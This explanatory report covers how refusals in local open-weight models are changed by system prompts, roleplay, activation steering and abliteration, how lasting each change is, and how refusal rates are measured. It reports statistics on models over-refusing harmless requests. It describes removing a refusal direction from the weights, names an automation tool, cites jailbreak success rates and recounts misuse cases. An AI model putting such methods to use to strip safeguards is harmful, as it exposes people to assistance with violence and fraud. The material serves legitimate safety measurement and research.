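# System prompts, roleplay and abliteration: how refusals in local open-weight models are changed, and how lasting each change is

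## Refusals in open-weight models and what a local operator controls

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Developers train open-weight chat models to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. These refusals are meant to keep a model from, for example, helping someone build a bomb or run a scam. The training is imprecise, and the models also refuse some harmless requests, a fault researchers call over-refusal.

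People who run these models on their own machines change refusals mainly by using text or editing the model's parameters. The text can be a system prompt, which is placed before the conversation and tells the model how to behave, or a roleplay set up in the conversation itself. The best-known parameter edit is abliteration, which suppresses refusal without ordinary retraining. How long a change lasts depends largely on where it acts in the model's computation.

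### From tokens to a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted to numbers. From a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Nearly all current chat models are transformers, which are built from a stack of layers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes how they usually work. Every token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to that vector, and then a small neural network called an MLP processes the vector separately from the others and adds the result to it. This running vector, which every layer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts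 it into probabilities for the next token.

The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine what each layer computes. Only training or a deliberate edit changes them, so they stay the same while the model runs. Fine-tuning is further training on a comparatively small set of chosen examples.

A model refuses because certain requests produce activations (values in the residual stream) that make an apology the most likely way to begin its reply. The weight file contains no list of forbidden topics. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 open chat models depends heavily on a single "refusal direction", the direction along which activations on refused and answered requests differ on average. Abliteration was developed from that finding.

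### How developers train a model to refuse

Developers first train a base model on a very large amount of text, and it continues whatever text it receives. They then fine-tune it on conversations to change which continuations are likely. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open-weight models, explains that the resulting chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens.

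*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on its own open model, gives an example of how refusals are trained. NVIDIA collected unsafe prompts from existing datasets, including some built on common jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals), and balanced them with safe ones. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, NVIDIA paired the unsafe prompts with suitable refusals. Answers to prompts about self-harm, for instance, encouraged the use of a helpline. Later, NVIDIA trained a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. The better answer was the safe one if the prompt was harmful and an ordinary reply if it was harmless. The worse answer to a harmless prompt was an over-refusal, which NVIDIA produced by prompting models to refuse.

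*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports that training a model on refusals written by people, to which the model had assigned low probability, inflated its refusal rate and made it lose other skills. Training on refusals the model had generated itself had neither effect.

Most of a chat model's refusals seem to come from instruction tuning. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) compares base models with their finished versions. Attack prompts in many languages succeeded 19.8% of the time on the Llama-3.1 base model and 0.8% of the time after instruction tuning. Refusals of harmless prompts also increased, but by very different amounts. On a set of harmless English prompts, the refusal rate rose from 3.0% to 52.5% in Olmo-3 and from 2.1% to 4.6% in Llama-3.1. The base version of Qwen3.5 is an exception, since it already refused 27.9% of those prompts. One possible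 reason is that Qwen's pretraining text contains conversations with assistants, but the comparison does not test that.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the same three base models to refuse in three different ways. The table first gives the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that the model carried out, according to a judge model. It then gives the over-refusal rate on 250 harmless prompts worded to look dangerous.

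| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| The same, with written reasoning before each decision | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| Preference training (ORPO) | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Every method cut attack success, but the resulting over-refusal ranged from almost none to more than half of the harmless prompts. The preference-trained models were trained on a different set of prompts than the other two groups, so their low attack success may not be due entirely to the method. Still, two models described as refusing harmful requests can differ widely in what they refuse, and a local operator starts with whatever refusal behavior the developer's training produced.

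### Where the system prompt sits

A chat template, a short piece of code that comes with the model, converts the separate messages shown in chat software into the single sequence of tokens that the model receives. It labels each message with a role, usually system, user or assistant, and marks the boundaries with control tokens that the model was trained on during fine-tuning. The system message normally goes first. Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens* explains that the model reads the whole conversation each time rather than remembering it. When the user asks a second question, the software therefore sends the system text, the first question, the first answer and the new question, followed in most formats by a marker that opens the assistant's turn.

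A system prompt therefore affects every reply for as long as the software keeps sending it. The model processes the prompt as tokens like any others, and follows it only to the extent that training has taught it to follow text in that position.

An operator who writes no system prompt may still be using one, because a model's chat template can add it. When a conversation has no system message, the template for SmolLM2, a small model from Hugging Face, inserts a sentence naming the model and its maker. Llama 3.2's template adds a system message with two dates.

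Some models have no system role. Google's Gemma models up to the third generation have only two roles, user and model, and Google tells developers to put system-level instructions inside the first user prompt. In Gemma 2, a rule about how to behave therefore shares a turn with the user's request, with no marker between them. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* introduces a system role. Operators can also change the template themselves, just as they can change the system prompt. Before Gemma 4, lunahr posted a rewritten Gemma 2 template in *System prompts CAN be enabled with this model* that accepts a system message and places its text ahead of the first user turn. Google's Gemma 2 format has no such position, so the model may not give the text any special weight even though the template accepts it.

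### What drops away without a provider

People use a hosted model through a company's servers, so the company can screen messages, watch for misuse, close accounts or replace the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can release filters alongside an open-weight model, but anyone who runs the model can trivially switch them off. Once the weights are public, nobody can monitor use centrally or recall copies. OpenAI withdrew a 2025 update of its hosted GPT-4o after outside testers found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

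On a local machine, the only remaining sources of refusals are the model's weights and the text in its context, and the operator can change both.

### Who wants refusals changed, and why

Over-refusal is the easiest motive to document for changing a model's refusals. Neuwinger and colleagues took harmful questions, replaced the dangerous terms with harmless ones, and tested current open models on the results in up to 60 languages. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8% of one set of these questions and 45.1% of another, while Google's Gemma-4-31B refused 3.2% and 7.5%. These figures may overstate over-refusal, because safety experts who checked a sample agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

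The most concrete example comes from security work. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, and the company wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the guardrails of hosted models blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. It mentions no edit to the model's refusals, so the episode supports having a local model more than it supports altering one. Hanna Foerster of Cambridge University told Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, that some providers offer special access for defensive research, but that academics who study offensive capabilities find it much harder to get.

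Fiction is a common reason for wanting fewer refusals, but it has been poorly measured. A crime or horror writer may need a convincing threat from a villain, and a writer of erotica needs scenes that many chat models decline. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, found several accounts on X whose owners said they had used abliterated models for pornography. This is some evidence of demand, but not much evidence about novelists. Even specialists find it hard to judge which fictional requests are harmful. In the study by Neuwinger and colleagues, experts who rejected a "harmless" label often did so because a fictional or softened version of a request still seemed harmful to them.

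A Chinese model may decline to discuss events that the Chinese government censors, which matters well beyond China. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese-built and open-weight. Political influence can also slant the answers a model does give. While preparing training data for *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA found that some of the models it used to write examples occasionally aligned with particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives, and it filtered those examples out. There is no obvious reason why an edit aimed at refusals should remove such a slant, since the model is not refusing.

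WYSU reports two examples of deliberate misuse. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building, and a cybercrime forum user looking for help with scam calls was recommended Heretic, a tool that automates abliteration. Vicens, in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, reports that researchers found hundreds of self-hosted models with their guardrails removed. These are anecdotes and partial counts, because local use leaves no record with any provider. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, responds that models are tools like search engines, and that a very small set of companies should not decide what is acceptable. This is a serious argument about power, but it does not address the concern of Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, who told the same reporter that some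 abliterated models cheerfully encourage the user's plan, which a search engine does not do.

### A changed input or a changed model

A model's output depends on its weights *w*, the system text *s* and the conversation so far *c*. A system prompt changes *s* and a roleplay usually changes *c*, but both leave *w* as the developer released it. If the operator deletes the added text, the model refuses as it did before. Abliteration changes *w*, so the edited model processes every input, whoever wrote it, until the operator loads the original file again.

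Activation steering falls between prompting and editing the weights. It adds or removes a direction in the residual stream while the model runs, leaving the weights unchanged. It affects every input until the operator switches it off. Arditi and colleagues show that removing the refusal direction at run time is mathematically equivalent to editing it out of the weights, but only the edit is stored in the model file.

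Durability can mean at least five things, and a change may be durable in one sense but not in another, so prompts can't simply be classed as temporary and weight edits as permanent.

1. Across requests: does a change that worked on one request work on the next, with a different subject, wording or language? For text this is often doubtful. Neuwinger and colleagues put 200 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B inside ten different jailbreak framings each. A single framing drew out harmful content for 20.0% of the requests, and at least one of the ten did so for 60.0%, so a framing that failed on a request often gave way to another that worked.

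2. Across the turns of a conversation: does the change still hold after forty exchanges? A system prompt stays at the top while the text below it grows, and its influence can weaken, an effect known as instruction drift. An edit to the weights acts equally on every token, but a long conversation can still contain material that leads the model to refuse.

3. Against contrary instructions: what happens when other text tells the model to do the opposite? Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-2 7B and measured an attack success rate of 79.9% without a system prompt. With the model's default prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, the rate was 22.6%. Qwen 7B hardly moved, at 74.8% without its much sparser default prompt and 79.2% with it.

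4. In copies: does the change travel with the model file? An edit to the weights does. A system prompt does not, unless someone writes it into the chat template as a default message, in the way SmolLM2's makers did.

5. After further training: does the change survive when someone fine-tunes the model again, perhaps for an unrelated purpose? Casper and colleagues warn that even benign fine-tuning can undo a developer's safeguards, and the same question applies to an operator's edit. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), two versions of a model went through identical reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles. They reached almost the same accuracy, 40.0% and 39.8%, and yet their refusal behaviour diverged.

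## How a change in refusals is measured

To find out whether a change in refusals has lasted, researchers send the model a fixed set of requests, label each response, and compare its refusal rate with the original model's. A person can usually recognise a refusal at a glance, but one study can produce tens of thousands of responses, so researchers leave most of the labelling to software. Different software can give quite different results.

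### The test requests

Five public test sets are common in this research.

| Test set | Contents |
|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful requests in ten categories, including malware, fraud, privacy and disinformation, and 100 harmless ones |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests. Refusal studies often use only the 159 "standard" ones, which cover topics such as cybercrime, weapons, drugs and harassment, and leave out those that involve copyright or need extra context |
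| StrongREJECT | 313 harmful questions, with a method for scoring how useful the answers are |
| XSTest | 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast |
| OR-Bench | About 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, including about 1,000 especially hard ones, and 600 harmful prompts as a check |

A test needs both harmful and harmless prompts because a model can get a perfect safety score on the harmful ones by refusing everything, or show no over-refusal on the harmless ones by refusing nothing.

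The choice of prompts can also change the result. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested ten open models and 42 edited versions of them on 972 harmful prompts. Most of the prompts came from JailbreakBench, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and XSTest, but 200 were requests for malicious code from a collection Young had compiled. Those 200 were about a fifth of the total, yet they accounted for 52% of the average difference in refusal between older and newer releases before any editing. The four public sets date from 2023 and 2024, before any of the ten models came out, so developers may have trained on them, which could make a model refuse more often on the test than elsewhere.

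### Searching for refusal phrases

The simplest measure is a search for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues used a list of twelve, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and counted a response as a refusal if any of them appeared anywhere in it. The abliteration tool Heretic searches the first 100 tokens of each response for 33 words and phrases. It uses this method because it has to compare many versions of an edit, and a phrase search takes almost no time.

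Arditi and colleagues also used a quicker measure that doesn't require generating a response. Each model tends to begin its refusals with one or two particular tokens, and the measure adds up the probabilities the model gives those tokens at the start of its reply. If the total is *P*, the refusal score is log(*P* / (1 − *P*)), which is above zero when *P* is more than one half. The score is only a rough guide. For Gemma, for example, it counts only the token for "I", which can also begin a helpful answer.

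A phrase search can be wrong in either direction, as the same study shows with examples from models edited for it. An edited Qwen 72B, asked for a script for breaking into a chemical or biological facility, first said it could not provide scripts for illegal activities and then outlined how to do it. The phrase search counted this as a refusal, but a judge model labelled it unsafe. An edited Llama-3 70B, asked for proof that the Earth is flat, offered to help and then explained that the Earth is roughly spherical. An edited Gemma 7B, asked for a bomb tutorial, gave a confident recipe that the judge rated safe. The last two responses contained no refusal phrase, but neither gave the user anything harmful.

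### Using another model as the judge

A judge model reads the request and the response and assigns a label or a score. Different judges measure different things. WildGuard, an open judge from the Allen Institute for AI, gives separate labels for refusal and for harmful content. HarmBench's classifier decides whether the response carried out the harmful request, and the share of responses that did is the attack success rate. StrongREJECT also measures how useful the answer is. It gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer between 0 and 1 by averaging the judge's ratings of how specific and how convincing it is, so a vague or absurd answer scores low even if the model did not refuse.

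A model that doesn't refuse may still often give an answer that isn't harmful. WildGuard was used to identify which responses from Young's larger edited models were not refusals. HarmBench's classifier labelled 75.1% of those responses harmful, while WildGuard labelled only 55.8% harmful.

Researchers also need to check the judges against people. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) had two people label ten models' responses to ten prompts, with and without a refusal direction removed while the models ran. They agreed on 195 of 200 responses. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 matched them best, with a correlation of about 0.98, compared with about 0.75 for a phrase search. The phrase search counted too many refusals because harmless answers often contained stock disclaimers. Smaller open judges often counted too few because they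 missed indirect refusals and those mixed with partial help. Ten prompts is a small sample, and the correlation compares counts for each model, so it does not show how often a judge got individual responses right.

In the same study, each model labelled its own responses, but this worked badly. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all their responses to harmful prompts as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 did not label that way.

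Refusal wording can mislead judges as well as phrase searches. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a refusal to an otherwise unchanged harmful answer can make a judge label it harmless or refused. WildGuard was among the worst affected, probably because none of the 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in its training data had a harmful label. Answers from an edited model that apologises and then complies, like the Qwen 72B above, are therefore hard for WildGuard to classify too.

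### How far phrase searches and judges disagree

Young applied a phrase search and WildGuard to the same stored responses. When the search covered the first 100 tokens, as it does in Heretic, its average refusal rate over the 42 edited models was only 0.5 percentage points above WildGuard's. The averages were close because larger differences in opposite directions cancelled out. For individual models, the two rates differed by 7.0 points on average, and the phrase search's rate was significantly higher for 14 models and significantly lower for 11. Its rate was also 11.0 points higher than WildGuard's among responses that reached the 512-token limit, and 10.4 points lower among those that ended sooner.

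Searching the full response for phrases overcounted refusals relative to the judge, at 39.9% against 31.5%. Most of the extra matches contained only a warning word such as "illegal" or "harmful", not a statement that the model would not help. For one edited version of Gemma-4-31B, the phrase search flagged 22.3% of responses as refusals, while WildGuard flagged 0.6%.

Two measures can report the same rate and still disagree about which responses are refusals. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on individual responses, after allowing for chance:

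κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of responses that both measures label the same way, and *p*ₑ is the share that would match if each measure kept its overall refusal rate but assigned labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The phrase search and WildGuard agreed on about 92% of full responses from the original models. They would have agreed on about 70% by chance, so kappa was 0.73. For the 32 edited versions of the larger models, agreement fell to about 72% and chance agreement to 53%, so kappa was 0.40. Across all 42 edited models, kappa was 0.39.

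Young had no human labels, so these figures cannot show which measure was right. WildGuard agreed well with a second judge, Qwen3Guard, with a kappa of 0.82 after editing, but two judges can make the same mistakes. An earlier comparison that Young cites gives some reason to prefer the judge, because agreement with human labels was higher for WildGuard (kappa 0.61) than for phrase matching (0.37). Judges fine-tuned for the task reached about 0.81. Phrase matching seems to be a smaller problem on unmodified models. The OR-Bench paper tested six and found gaps of 0.2 to 5.5 points between phrase matching and a GPT-4 judge. An abliteration tool's own count of remaining refusals is therefore hard to compare with a refusal rate that a study measured with a judge.

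### Variation between runs

Editing the same model twice by the same method can produce two models with different refusal rates. Heretic searches for good settings partly at random. In Young's study, each search tried 100 combinations of settings, the first 30 chosen at random. Young changed the random seed and repeated the search for ten pairings of model and method, using two small Qwen models. The refusal rate changed significantly in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2 points.

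Young estimated from these pairs that a single run had a standard deviation of 9.2 points. The difference between two separately edited models has a larger standard deviation, 9.2 × √2 or about 13 points, because both runs vary. Young therefore treated differences of less than about 26 points (two standard deviations) as possible noise. In the main study, 11 of the 16 comparisons between older and newer releases fell within that range.

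The margin of error printed next to a refusal rate usually accounts only for the number of prompts, not for variation between runs. If a model refuses a share *p* of *n* prompts, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a refusal rate of 50%, the 95% margin is about 10 points either way with 100 prompts and about 3 points with 972. Adding prompts reduces this margin but does not reduce variation between runs.

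The 9.2-point estimate is uncertain. It comes from models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. Three of the ten repeats also changed the batch size, and without them the estimate is 7.2 points.

### Refusal, compliance and incoherent output

An edit can damage a model so badly that it repeats itself or produces nonsense. A test that sorts responses only into refusals and non-refusals counts this output as non-refusals, so an edit that destroyed the model completely could have a refusal rate of zero and appear successful.

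Young therefore put incoherent output in a separate category before dividing the rest into refusal and compliance. The software flagged empty responses, heavily repeated phrases, long runs of a single character and unprintable text. But a recheck cleared 119 of the 162 responses first flagged for repeated characters, mainly coherent code with long hexadecimal numbers or lines drawn with symbols.

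Incoherent output was rare in this study, at no more than 0.6% of any original or edited model's responses. One likely reason is that Young limited each edit's KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted next-word probabilities moved from the original's. A weakness of the compliance results is that 65.8% of the responses that were not refusals reached the 512-token limit, so the judges saw only the beginning of those answers.

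The choice of measure can matter a lot. Suppose an edited model receives 100 harmful requests and both judges label every response correctly.

| Response | Number | Phrase search | Refusal judge | Harm judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses with a stock phrase | 20 | Refusal | Refusal | Not harmful |
| Refuses in other words | 5 | Not refusal | Refusal | Not harmful |
| Uses a stock phrase, then gives a harmful answer | 15 | Refusal | Not refusal | Harmful |
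| Gives a harmful answer directly | 40 | Not refusal | Not refusal | Harmful |
| Answers willingly, but with nothing harmful | 12 | Not refusal | Not refusal | Not harmful |
| Produces nonsense | 8 | Not refusal | Not refusal | Not harmful |

The phrase search finds 35 refusals, so the edit appears to have worked on 65% of the requests. The refusal judge finds 25, which raises the figure to 75%. The harm judge finds 55 harmful answers, for an attack success rate of 55%. Sorting the responses into three classes gives 25 refusals, 67 cases of compliance and 8 incoherent responses. If a clumsier edit made ten of the 25 refusals incoherent, the refusal judge's figure would rise to 85%, even though the model would have answered no more requests.

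### What a single-turn test leaves out

These tests usually send each request once, in a new conversation. Young used English prompts and one short system prompt, switched off the models' written reasoning, and had the software pick the most probable token every time. Chat software often picks at random from the likely tokens instead, so a model can refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next.

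A single-turn test can show whether a change works across many different requests. It cannot detect instruction drift or show whether a character set up twenty messages earlier still affects the model's refusals, because no conversation comes between the system prompt and the request. To find out whether a change survives contrary instructions or further training, researchers have to add the instructions or do the training and then test again.

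A model with a low refusal rate on single requests can still be likely to refuse at least once in a long conversation. If a model had a 5% chance of refusing at each turn, and the turns were independent, the chance of at least one refusal in 20 turns would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real turns are not independent, because each turn's input includes the model's earlier replies. One refusal may make another more likely, and a run of compliant answers may make one less likely, so the rate for whole conversations has to be measured on whole conversations.

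## What system-prompt instructions change, and for how long

A system prompt's effect on refusals is hard to predict. A prompt written to reduce over-refusal can increase it, and many instructions lose much of their influence as a conversation gets longer.

### How the text reaches a refusal

Every token after the system prompt can draw information from it through attention. Each layer has several attention heads. A head computes a query vector *q* for the current token and a key vector *k* for every token so far, and the weight it puts on token *j* is

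*α*ⱼ = exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σᵢ exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*)

where *d* is the length of the vectors. The head then adds a mixture of information from all those tokens, in proportion to their weights, to the current token's residual stream. An instruction about refusals can therefore change the activations at the point where the reply begins, and so change which first word is most likely. The weights add up to 1, so the system prompt competes for attention with everything after it.

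*Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the word probabilities that the instruction has to shift. Qwen3-8B refused when asked how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. The most likely first words of its reply were "I" (60.8%), "As" (20.7%) and "It" (16.1%). "Sure" was also in the top five, at 0.4%, but software that always picks the most probable word would never choose it.

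Qi and colleagues then tried four system prompts on the same model, ranging from one that put helpfulness before safety to one that told it to refuse everything. The prompts that stressed safety increased refusals of harmless requests, but the refusal rate did not reach 100%. Models often fail to follow more ordinary instructions too. *DIAL* (2026), a study of how to adjust the strength of an instruction, tested six open-weight models on 541 prompts with requirements that software can check, such as a format or a length. The models met every requirement in 53.4% to 83.4% of the prompts.

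### Contexts, policies and orders

A system prompt can state a context, set a policy or order the model never to refuse. These approaches differ in how much the model's training still determines whether it refuses.

A system prompt can give the model context, for example that it serves a hospital pharmacy. A question about a lethal dose is then more likely to be routine. The model still has to decide whether to answer, and it cannot check whether the context is true.

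A policy sets how the model should treat a class of requests. For example, it might allow the model to analyze extremist texts but not write new ones. The model has to classify each request, so the policy works only as well as that classification.

A system prompt that tells the model never to refuse doesn't require it to judge which requests are allowed, but it conflicts directly with the model's refusal training. If the prompt resembles the jailbreak prompts that developers such as NVIDIA include in that training, it could make a refusal more likely. A model can also decline the instruction itself. In *DIAL*, a prompt asked Phi-4 for an "evil" character, and the model scored 0.0 out of 100 for that character.

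*RefusalBench* (2026), a test of refusals on biology questions, compares having no system prompt with prompts that give the model a professional role, present the user as legitimate, or tell the model to refuse when in doubt. In its main test, which used one neutral prompt, the open-weight models DeepSeek R1 and Mistral Large 3 refused 11.9% and 0.9% of harmless requests, while Claude Opus 4.7, a hosted model, refused 78.3%. A permissive prompt could therefore lower Mistral Large 3's rate by less than one percentage point.

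### Fewer over-refusals, more harmful answers

A prompt can reduce over-refusal by helping the model tell harmless requests from harmful ones, or simply by making it less ready to refuse anything. The title of *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) states its finding, that prompts mostly do the latter. "Response bias" is the model's overall readiness to refuse, and "discriminability" is how well it separates the two kinds of request. The standard measure of discriminability is

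*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *H* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, *F* is the share of harmless ones it refuses, and *z* converts each share to a position on the normal curve.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, so that *d*′ is 1.28 + 0.84, or 2.12. If a permissive prompt reduces over-refusal to 5% and leaves *d*′ unchanged, the model will refuse only 68% of harmful requests and carry out 32%, up from 10%. A prompt that also helped the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, perhaps by supplying useful context, would achieve the same reduction in over-refusal with fewer harmful requests carried out.

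Qi and colleagues found a real case of this trade-off when they compared five ways of reducing over-refusal on three open-weight models. The table below gives the results for three of the methods. The first is a system prompt that other researchers wrote to reduce over-refusal. The second, SelfCD, runs the model with and without a system prompt that stresses safety, measures how the prompt changes the next-word probabilities, and shifts them the opposite way for every request. The third, AdaCD, is Qi and colleagues' own method. It compares the probabilities with and without the order to refuse everything, and decides at each word whether to shift them toward or away from refusal.

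Each cell gives the average refusal rate on three sets of harmless prompts, then the refusal rate on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests. WildGuard classified each response as a refusal or not.

| Model | No change | Prompt against over-refusal | SelfCD | AdaCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32.6% / 99% | 46.4% / 99% | 19.9% / 85% | 16.6% / 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.2% / 100% | 39.9% / 99% | 36.5% / 90% | 33.0% / 100% |
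| Qwen3 8B | 14.8% / 99% | 22.7% / 100% | 8.7% / 88% | 7.9% / 100% |

The prompt against over-refusal backfired on two of the three models. On OR-Bench alone, it raised Llama 3's refusals of harmless prompts from 67.2% to 93.0%. Qi and colleagues don't explain why. Discussing harmful and harmless requests in the prompt may make harm more prominent in the context, or the prompt may suit only the models it was written for.

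SelfCD reduced over-refusal, but it also let through 10 to 14 more of the 100 harmful requests than the unchanged models did. AdaCD avoided this increase, so it is possible to reduce over-refusal without letting through more harmful requests. But AdaCD also changes how the software chooses each word, which a system prompt can't do.

### Adding caution with a prompt

Many of the system prompts that have been tested are meant to make models more careful. A small student experiment compared eight system-prompt configurations on two open-weight models. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B had little specific safety training, while RealSafe-R1-8B had been trained further to refuse harmful requests. The configurations were no system prompt, a few sentences asking for a helpful and harmless assistant, eight general principles, thirty lines of rules, and the four possible combinations of those three texts. Each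 run used 400 prompts from OR-Bench, half of them harmful, and the student ran every configuration three times.

Every system prompt greatly increased the DeepSeek model's refusals of harmful requests. With a suitable prompt, the model came within 5% of RealSafe's refusal rate on these requests. But it refused only about half as many of the hardest harmless requests as RealSafe did, and between a tenth and a fifth as many of the ordinary ones. The few-sentence prompt caused the most refusals of harmless requests, perhaps because it gave so little guidance on telling them from harmful ones.

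RealSafe refused 98–100% of the hardest harmless prompts whatever its system prompt said. This suggests that system prompts can add refusals to a permissive model more easily than they can remove them from a strict one, although none of the system prompts was written mainly to reduce over-refusal. The comparison is also rough, because the two models have different base models (Qwen3 and Llama 3.1) and over-refusal rates varied a lot between runs. In a follow-up with three hosted models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash), system prompts increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-4o did not react to the few-sentence prompt as the DeepSeek model had.

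*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) also found mixed effects. Its tests split a harmful goal into fragments that the model had to combine before it could recognise the harm. A system prompt asking the model to consider the harm of the combined information improved safety on all three models tested, but its effect on refusals of legitimate requests varied by model.

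Tests of permissive prompts on unedited open-weight models seem to be much rarer. Qi and colleagues tested a helpfulness-first prompt, but only on Qwen3-8B and only with harmless requests, so the test didn't measure how many harmful requests the model would answer under that prompt. The evidence for the trade-off comes mainly from methods like SelfCD, which reverse the effect of a safety prompt.

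### Refusals that exist only in the system prompt

Companies often want an assistant to refuse harmless questions outside its job. Ordinary refusal training doesn't teach a model to do this, so these refusals depend almost entirely on the system prompt. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OFFTOPICEVAL*, tested how well 20 open-weight models followed such instructions. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including one for a bank and one for a human resources department. Each prompt listed what the assistant should and should not do, and included a reply to give when a request was out of scope.

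For off-topic requests, Lei and colleagues used 3,351 general-knowledge questions, both in their original form and rewritten by a model to look like part of the assistant's job. The largest Qwen-3 model refused 99.3% of the undisguised English questions but only 28.7% of the disguised ones. Llama-3.1 8B refused 25.5% of the undisguised questions and 1.6% of the disguised ones. Among the larger models of each family, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model refused the most disguised questions, 76.4%, but it also refused 27% of the questions it was supposed to answer.

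More detailed instructions usually helped models refuse off-topic questions, but could also make them refuse valid ones. Lei and colleagues divided the system prompt into eight parts and added them one at a time. Llama-3.3 70B refused 18.4% of plain off-topic questions with only the first part and 70.7% with all eight, though it did better with six. Mistral's refusals of disguised questions rose from 6.8% to 76.6%, but its acceptance of valid questions fell from 90.6% to 71.7%.

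Other settings can matter as much as the system prompt's wording. Qwen-3 32B can answer directly or write out its reasoning first, using the same weights. It refused 96.5% of the plain off-topic questions when answering directly and 37.9% when reasoning. A system prompt that works may therefore stop working when an operator switches on reasoning.

These results show how well models follow a rule that exists only in the prompt. They can't be used to estimate how often models comply with harmful requests, because the off-topic questions were harmless and would not normally trigger a model's trained refusals.

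### How instructions weaken as a conversation grows

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chat model talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. In each of eight rounds, they replaced the latest message with a test question and used a short program to score how well the answer followed the system prompt. If the instruction was to reply in French, for example, the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French. The 100 instructions covered languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice responses and facts to remember.

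In 200 conversations between two copies of Llama-2-chat 70B, the model gradually stopped following its own instructions and began to follow the other copy's, which it could only have inferred from that copy's messages.

Declining attention to the system prompt may explain why models follow it less as a conversation goes on. Li and colleagues measured the share of attention that went to the system prompt in one attention head of Llama-2 7B over 12 conversations. The share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Conversation length alone can't explain that pattern. If attention were spread evenly, the share would fall steadily as the model wrote, and a 200-token system prompt would receive 20% of attention in a 1,000-token conversation and 5% in a 4,000-token one. Li and colleagues theorize that the model's own words stay within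 a narrow range of internal representations, while the other speaker's words widen it. Their measurements show only that attention and obedience declined together, and they present the causal link as a hypothesis.

*DIAL* found a much faster decline. An instruction to express a certain concept appeared in the first user message of a ten-turn conversation, and judge models scored how strongly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. The average was 1.44 in the first turn, 0.64 in the second and 0.20 in the tenth, almost the same as the 0.16 for a model with no instruction. The drop may have been so sudden because each turn was a new request, and a model could reasonably take an instruction attached to the first request to apply only to that one. A system prompt is more clearly meant for the whole conversation.

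In the same experiment, steering the model's activations at every token kept more of the effect, but the score still fell from 1.55 in the first turn to 0.69 in the tenth. So even a change applied at every token can weaken as earlier messages accumulate.

### Whether the drift stops

Studies disagree about whether instruction drift levels off, partly because they measure different things. In *Drift No More?* (2025), Dongre, Rossi and colleagues had open-weight models play customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging an item or booking a flight. At each turn, the researchers calculated the KL divergence between the model's next-word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which they treated as a reliable guide to behaviour that fits the goal. The divergence fluctuated within a fairly narrow range and did not keep growing.

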